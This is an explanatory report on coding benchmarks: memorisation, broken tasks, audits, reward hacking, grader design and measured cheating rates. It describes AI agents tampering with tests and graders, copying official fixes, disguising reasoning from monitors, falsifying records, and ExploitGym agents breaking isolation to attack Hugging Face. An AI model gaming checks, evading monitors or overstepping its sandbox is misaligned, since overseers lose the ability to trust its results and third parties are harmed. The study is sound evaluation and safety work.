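Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is about 469 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside the flawed group, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5 passed at least 59.

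Part of the explanation may be that the ceiling was too low. An agent can still pass a flawed task if it guesses what the tests require, and better models are more likely to guess correctly. For example, `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and a model can often infer a project's conventions from the surrounding code.

The other likely explanation is memory. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model said that such a parameter was perhaps added "around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django versions. It had evidently learned this from release notes or similar text.

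To see how widely models had memorized the tasks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each task. GPT-5 had the correct answers and varied its prompts to draw out memorized details, while another model checked that the prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced some details exactly. Gemini 3 Flash produced the text of the issue and the changed lines of code when given only a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that a Django fix had added.

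### How much does memory raise the scores?

These examples prove that models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. Anthropic tried to measure the effect for Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared every patch with the reference patch and estimated how likely it was that the patch came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then rescored its models without the flagged tasks. A deliberately strict filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, that lead was 13.1 points before filtering.

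The evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that memorisation does not explain the improvement, but it is weaker support for the 93.9% score itself. The filter checks for copied code and comments, so it could easily miss a solution where the model had memorised only that the tests require `edit_only` and wrote everything else afresh. Anthropic also reports a pattern consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks that the filter flagged.

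Outside researchers have reached different estimates. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the success rates of the ten leading entries. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, which would lower a score of 80% to about 71%. The fall exceeded 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours of work and stayed below 10% on shorter ones. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, the rates fell by up to 55.9%. These figures may overstate how much memorization raised the scores, because a model might have solved some of the removed tasks without having memorized the fix.

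*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that models could recall which file needed changing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% elsewhere. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that the benchmark's screeners deliberately kept clearly written issues, which could make the right file easier to identify without remembering it. Its own review of SWE-bench Verified and a public leaderboard found many places where contamination was possible but fewer where it was confirmed.

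A model can be trained on most of a test without scoring much higher as a result. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts, in its training text. It then rewrote 100 of the questions to change the correct answer, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models scored higher on the new questions than on the originals. This method is better than looking for copied text because remembering the old answer no longer helps, but a bug in a real project is harder to rewrite than a chart question.

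### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the fixes often span several files. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This rapid rise was one reason OpenAI audited the benchmark, and it published the audit in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

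An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers judged each suspicious task, forming their own opinion before they saw the AI analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true figure could be higher.

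OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds:

- tests that insist on details of the code that the description does not mention;
- descriptions that omit requirements which the tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer;
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes;
- descriptions that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case from the library catalogue OpenLibrary in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

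If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed dozens of broken tasks. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and good guesses and memory may explain others. Some of the agents being tested also found the official fix in the project's stored history or online.

OpenAI retracted its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement.

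### Defects that lower scores and defects that raise them

Not all benchmark flaws make AI look better than it is. In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI published a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

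| Main defect | Usual effect on scores | Tasks repaired or discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or its set-up can decide the result | Too low | 247 |
| The tests require something the instructions never state | Too low | 141 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | Too low | 15 |
| The tests check too little | Too high | 34 |
| The instructions give away part of the solution | Too high | 22 |
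| Other | Unclear | 21 |

For 223 of the 247 tasks in the first row, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to stop them running unrelated tests. Such a change does not necessarily alter any results. Even without that row, defects that cause false fails outnumber defects that raise scores by 156 to 56.

Whether an audit finds more false fails or false passes depends partly on what it examines. OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, so it was bound to find mostly false fails. Researchers who started from successful patches found false passes. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study of the original SWE-bench in which 32.67% of successful patches had the solution in the issue or its comments. According to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), success rates fell by more than half after researchers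 filtered out such leaks and tests too weak to distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

Correcting for only one kind of error can be worse than correcting for neither. Suppose 16 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, and an agent solves 70 of the other 84, including 8 only because it remembered the answers. Its score is 70%. Subtracting only the remembered answers gives 62%, and removing only the impossible tasks gives 83%. Making both corrections gives 62 of 84, or 74%. The uncorrected score is closer to 74% than either partly corrected score is.

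Sceptics of AI often emphasise contamination more than unfair tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) contrasts scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with roughly 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release. It presents SWE-Bench Pro as a contamination-resistant test on code that is not publicly available, though it acknowledges that harder tasks explain some of the gap. But the 23.3% that OpenAI cites was for the public part of the benchmark, which uses public code, and the best score on that part had more than tripled within eight months.

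Flawed tasks can also change rankings, although rankings are more dependable than absolute scores (see the previous section). In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the official fixes, and replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

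### Repairing tasks with AI help

Dan and colleagues used AI agents to find defects and people to confirm them. One agent compared the instructions for each task with its tests and reference patch. Separately, coding agents attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. Together the two audits flagged 200 tasks, coincidentally the same number as in OpenAI's agent review. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking them, about two hours per task.

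The team corrected instructions but would not loosen a test to match them, because that would change what the benchmark measured. They accepted a correction only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, used the new instructions to write a solution that passed the hidden tests.

One repaired task asks for a scan of installed Mac applications. The instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of the application's folder, which gives "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had passed, but five systems solved the task once the instructions said to remove ".app". The team examined 27 such corrections in detail. Before the corrections, every agent configuration had failed 18 of those tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18. For these tasks, at least, the earlier failures were weak evidence of what the agents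 could do.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised fixes in training, since the public projects are older than the models. The coding agents that helped find unfair tasks also ran on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the team was more likely to notice tasks that were unfair to those models than tasks unfair to others. Even a corrected test suite checks less than a project's maintainers would before accepting a patch.

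AI-assisted auditing is worth doing, but on present evidence it is better at finding unfair tests than weak ones. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Weak tests are harder to spot because the auditor has to imagine a fault that the test missed, whereas an unfair test rejects a reasonable patch that the auditor can examine. The agents in the V2 project also raised false alarms, especially about leaked solutions. A final review corrected the instructions of 116 further tasks, most of which the agents had not flagged.

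### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra wants a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. They would also publish a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He points out that OpenAI published the conclusions of both audits but not its verdict on each task.

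Those verdicts would also provide a rough test for contamination. If OpenAI named the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, anyone could compare a model's success rate on them with its rate on the other 418. A model that did almost as well on tasks with unguessable requirements as on fair ones would probably be reproducing memorized answers. That comparison could settle much of the argument about the 93.9% without another audit.

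An audit trail does not fix a benchmark, and the warnings companies already publish have little effect. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 still reports a SWE-Bench Pro score, with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation. Readers would be less likely to overlook a second score from a cleaner set of tasks than a footnote.

The trail should also describe the agent's set-up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports results that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, produced for its public dashboard. The small model GPT-5.4-nano solved 37.4% of the tasks with a bare command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's own Codex software. A buyer who compared the lower figure with a competitor's score from its best set-up would be misled even if every task were sound.

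### New tasks and private tasks

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use tasks created after the model was trained, so SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep collecting fresh issues. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports the view that only tests built after a model's training cutoff offer a durable fix. But a task taken from last week's pull request can have tests as narrow as those of a task from 2020, and nobody has had time to audit it. The tasks also change from month to month, so a higher score may only mean that the latest batch was easier.

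OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write to test models. This deals with both problems, because the developers can describe each task fully and write tests that accept any correct solution, but it costs far more than collecting pull requests. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a private benchmark that uses code licensed from real companies and involves work such as billing and tax calculations. The best system solved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so the result could have been quite different with another ten, and running each system several times on the same tasks does not reduce that uncertainty.

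Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from checking it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement lists a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. As Ganhotra notes, the announcement includes no results for other companies' models and doesn't describe the tasks or identify who vetted them. At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified turned out to be flawed even though professional developers had screened it. There is no reason to expect fewer mistakes in a benchmark that only its owner can inspect, and the owner has little incentive to publish the ones it finds. An independent auditor could examine private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish the defect rates, which would meet most of Ganhotra's demands without exposing the answers.

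### What developers rely on at the end of 2026

No single coding benchmark has taken SWE-bench Verified's place. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch still runs 484 of its tasks. SWE-Bench Pro V2 can separate cheaper and smaller models, and developers can use it to detect when an update has broken their agent. It cannot rank the leading models, except perhaps on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Even on that subset, the top four models' scores are too close to separate them.

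In September, the coding company Cognition reported results for its SWE-2 model on FrontierCode, DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks through a command line. Cognition publishes FrontierCode and also competes on it. Some Terminal-Bench tasks have also been unfair. When Anthropic ran Mythos Preview with corrected tasks and longer time limits, the model's score rose from 82% on version 2.0 to 92.1%.

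Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of benchmark now matters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 leads with 92.8%, compared with 91.4% for Fable 5.1 and 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3%, less than half the score of either other model.

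## How do models pass tests without doing the task?

Some agents passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by finding the official fix instead of writing their own. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a model's score is its reward. NIST, the American standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

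A model can learn to reward hack without intending to deceive anyone. A grader is a proxy for what a person wants, such as working software, and its verdict usually matches the one that person would give. But training reinforces whatever passes, including attempts the grader passes by mistake.

### How training finds a loophole

Suppose a coding model tries to fix the bug in 99% of its attempts, and 40% of those attempts fix it and pass the tests. In the other 1%, the model uses a loophole that always passes and fixes nothing. Suppose also that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. The odds of the model using the loophole then grow by a factor of 2.5 (1/0.4) each round.

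| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the loophole | Attempts that pass | Attempts that fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 0.4% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement. In real training, the model's skill at the task usually improves too, and few loopholes work every time. Training can't reinforce a loophole until the model has tried it, so a model that explores more widely has more chances to find one.

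Search can produce the same result without any training. An agent might write a hundred patches for a bug it cannot fix and submit whichever one passes. If the tests accept any of them, it will submit a wrong patch.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes." Goodhart's law is now usually stated more simply as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, and all four occur with tests of AI.

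Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose a program's score *M* is its real quality *G* plus random noise:

*M* = *G* + noise

The program with the highest score is probably good, but probably also lucky. If quality and luck follow bell curves of equal width, a program that scores 20 points above average is typically only 10 points better than average. Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which would probably produce a better team than choosing at random.

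In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high score on a measure leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer works. The `kernS` test in SymPy can separate good patches from bad ones among the patches programmers normally write. It was never needed to catch a patch that recognises one expression and returns the expected answer, because hardly any programmer would submit one.

Causal Goodhart happens when a model acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Good answers tend to be long because they contain more information, but a model that learns to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative.

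Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. An agent that tampers with its own tests resembles the breeders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover this variant because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their graders. It warned that its results might not hold once models could do so, as coding agents now can.

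### What a good grader needs

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that checking code has become harder than writing it. The team judges graders by three qualities. A scalable grader is practical to use on the enormous number of attempts in a training run. A faithful grader reflects what the user really wants, and a robust one stays faithful when a model tries many ways to score well.

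According to the team, most graders have only two of these qualities. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wants. Language models used as judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

In its work on web pages, the team first used a language model to score each page by comparing its code and screenshots with a checklist. Models trained on those scores wrote longer and longer code, because length raised the score. The team then built a judge that clicks through the page in a real browser. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the pages scored better on tests. The checklist judge had ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. A judge that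 ranks models well can therefore still give a poor training signal, because training relies on verdicts about individual attempts.

An agent judged whole programs written from a description. It sometimes approved code it had read but never run, repaired faults before grading, or argued that a failed test did not matter. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 59.6%.

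The team considers users the most faithful graders. It trained a model directly on engineers' reactions in 125,528 coding sessions, and the model scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% after ordinary training on the same data. The team chose not to condense those reactions into a fixed scoring model because it expected a stronger coding model to exploit the difference between what the scoring model rewarded and what users meant.

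### Suspect behaviour that does not pay

The Qwen team kept test suites as the grader for software repair and reviewed how its Qwen-Turbo model behaved in training. Overall, 60.0% of the model's attempts passed. The table lists seven kinds of behaviour that could let it pass without proper debugging.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
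| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Five of the seven were associated with a lower pass rate than average. The team credits its earlier precautions. It had removed later changes from each project's history, where the model might have found the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Only finding a solution elsewhere was still associated with a higher pass rate.

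That explanation is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if the model used these behaviours mainly when it was struggling with a task. Suppose it tampers only on tasks it would otherwise pass 10% of the time, and tampering raises its pass rate to 40%. The table would show a 40% pass rate for tampering, well below the 60% average, even though tampering had quadrupled the model's chance of passing. Training would then reinforce tampering. Comparing attempts at the same task would distinguish between the two explanations.

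### Training with a filter and a monitor

The Qwen team added two defences. An AI agent first screened the training tasks for unclear instructions and for tests that did not match them. Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so some of their apparent difficulty came from poor grading. Training on the screened tasks improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

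The second defence was a monitor that examined the whole attempt. It recorded the commands the model ran, the files it opened and its use of the network, and it reduced the reward when these matched a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched new attempts for shortcuts the monitor had missed, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

With these defences in place, the share of attempts that passed by a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three benchmarks. The share that passed without being flagged, which the team calls "clean", rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures compare training with and without the monitor, so the monitor probably caused most of the improvement.

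| Benchmark | Flagged passes, without and with monitor | Clean passes, without and with monitor | All passes, without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The total pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, from an average of 68.8% to 61.1%. A company choosing between the two models by their ordinary scores would have picked the one that cheated more.

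The rise in clean passes does not mean that the model became 20 points better at repairing software. A flagged pass counts as a failure even if the model could have fixed the bug without a shortcut, so without the monitor, its ability to fix bugs without shortcuts was somewhere between 40.2% and 68.8%. The fall to 0.56% is also hard to interpret, because the monitor that counted the shortcuts was the one the model had trained against. The model may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have learned some that the monitor does not detect. An audit by people or a different monitor would help settle this.

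### Does every fixed grader eventually fail?

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. It recommends that developers keep improving the grader along with the model.

This is too strong as a universal law. In AlphaEvolve's hexagon problem, a more capable system has nothing to exploit if the program that measures the hexagon is sound. The team's argument concerns graders that stand in for a person's intentions, as most software tests do.

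Even there, the experiment doesn't test the claim directly. It compares a monitor the team kept updating with no monitor at all. A third training run, with a monitor the team never updated, would show whether the updates were necessary. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no single procedure can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every possible program. But the theorem isn't about how capable a model is, and it doesn't prevent a check from working on the particular programs a team cares about.

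In theory, the answer depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation, *M* = *G* + error, and examines the highest scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak, and pursuing the measure still does some good. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the top scores, so pursuing the measure further does harm. A loophole resembles the second case because it can give full marks to a worthless patch, although the mathematics does not carry over exactly to tests that only pass or fail.

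The claim also suggests that more capable models should cheat more under the same grader. Rogero's (2026) review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds mixed results. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern except among Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite. Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes the differences partly to how developers train their models.

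The team's recommendation is still sensible. A developer rarely knows which loopholes a new model will find, and checking again takes far fewer resources than training on a faulty reward for weeks. Even a grader with no loopholes stops being useful for training once every attempt passes.

### How common is cheating now?

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. For reward hacking, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

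*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent. The tracker therefore covers more than tricks aimed at a test, so its figures do not estimate how many benchmark passes are false.

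| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which makes the order of the best few models uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be luck. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

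Other tests have found cheating in nearly every model. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions. Rogero cites Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts.

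### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents break into practice software and retrieve secret data to prove they got in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

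After six days at OpenAI for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get a cheat past it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data for any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained the data improperly.

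The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up. They could have submitted the data and passed. Expecting a check kept many of them from the simplest form of cheating, but it also led them to put far more effort into a more harmful one.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's designers had overestimated what the flaw in the practice software allowed. This makes the defective tasks that auditors found in coding benchmarks look more serious. An impossible task lowers an honest agent's score, and in training it can do more harm by rewarding only cheating.

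The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the others. Wijk and colleagues inferred motives from this reasoning and from the messages, which may not reveal everything that influenced the agents. They had about 1,300 full records, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Rogero argues that training had encouraged it, since OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months without the company noticing.

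### What a low measured rate shows

Developers can reply that cheating is detectable and that some of them are reducing it. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. On Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Opus 5. Instructions also reduced cheating in Dreadnode's experiment, where strict rules and a warning that cheating would mean failure cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

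These are real improvements, and a buyer has good reason to prefer a model that cheats in 1% of runs to one that cheats in half of them. The reply about detection is weaker, because a collection of known incidents leaves out the ones nobody noticed. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators examined. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

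Measured rates of cheating also depend on who looks for it and how. According to Kouremetis, NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Dreadnode found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. The studies covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so differences in detection don't fully explain the gap. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

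An average over scenarios can hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the best result on Gray Swan's list. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating in a fifth of its runs. Small samples are also weak evidence that a model never cheats. A model that does not cheat in 300 independent runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as about 1%, or 10,000 runs in a million.

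Models can start cheating when tasks get harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and the lowest rate of cheating was 0%. But Rogero reports that models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

What an agent sees its teammates do may matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' work. There, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Developers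 increasingly run agents in teams, so a low cheating rate among agents tested alone may be a poor guide to how they will behave in use.

A low rate of detected cheating is therefore good evidence that a model rarely cheats in ways the auditor can recognise on similar tasks under similar conditions. The evidence is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested, and it doesn't cover an agent that passes legitimate tests while neglecting what the user asked for.

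### Defences for graders

Some graders are easy to defeat. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because those benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the agent could alter and then treated the results as valid.

The basic remedy is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long software projects, the grader works on a copy of the agent's code in a separate environment and treats that code as potentially hostile. Agents can practise on public checks, but in most tasks they are scored on different, hidden tests. The team also attacked its own graders before release and closed the loopholes it found. One cheat made encryption code appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the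 reference solution. A result that far above the best known legitimate one is worth investigating before anyone accepts it.

Hidden tests give less protection during training than during a single exam, because the model learns a little about what they accept from every reward, even if it never reads them. Developers can also monitor how the model works, but penalising it for what the monitor detects can teach it to hide what it is doing. Rogero describes research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to disguise that reasoning and kept cheating. The Qwen team's monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning, but it can still miss unfamiliar forms of cheating.

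Another defence is to limit the damage from any cheating that gets through. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published by Anthropic in 2026, says that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large model on many exploitable tasks, the effects spread beyond those tasks. Anthropic had earlier found that models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable greatly reduced this spread, apparently because the model was then following instructions instead of learning to defy them. The method has known gaps and does not make the test scores more accurate.

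All these defences take work, and most everyday tasks come without a grader. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write graders from the task description and accompanying files, without showing them any solutions or official tests. They measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of customer-service tasks, graders written by ordinary coding agents scored between 0.16 and 0.73, and those written with the team's own method reached 0.79. These graders erred mostly by rejecting correct work. Such errors give an agent fewer loopholes to exploit, but if a grader rejects every honest solution, the agent can pass only by cheating.

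## What happens when a coding agent checks its own work?

Most programming requests come without hidden tests, so a coding agent has to decide for itself when it has finished. It writes some code, runs whatever checks it has, reads the error messages and revises the code until the checks pass. Then it reports that the work is done.

Suppose an agent is writing the race organiser's sorting function from the first section. Its first draft sorts the times as text, which puts 101 minutes ahead of 58 because "1" comes before "5". A test fails, and the error message shows the expected order next to the actual one. The agent fixes the mistake in seconds, without anyone's help, by converting the times to numbers, and the test passes.

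The loop can only correct mistakes that a check reveals, so the source of the check matters a lot. The agent or somebody else may have written the tests, or a second model may review the code.

### When the checker shares the author's mistake

Suppose the agent removes repeated times because it mistakes them for accidental duplicates, and then writes a test in which 58, 58 and 61 should become 58 and 61. Its function passes this test, which a correct function would fail. Running the test again won't reveal the mistake, because the code and the test are based on the same misunderstanding.

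The cost of a shared misunderstanding is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts are wrong and the checker never rejects a right one. If the checker misses a fraction *m* of the wrong drafts, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong is

20*m* / (80 + 20*m*).

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 drafts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A checker that accepts all the right drafts but misses 10% of the wrong ones lets 2 wrong drafts through, so about 2.4% of the accepted work is wrong. If the checker misses 70% of them, because it usually misreads the request in the same way as the author, it lets 14 through, and the share rises to about 15%.

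A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checkers that each independently miss 10% of wrong drafts together miss 1%, which leaves about 0.25% errors. But if the second checker misses exactly the same drafts as the first, it adds nothing.

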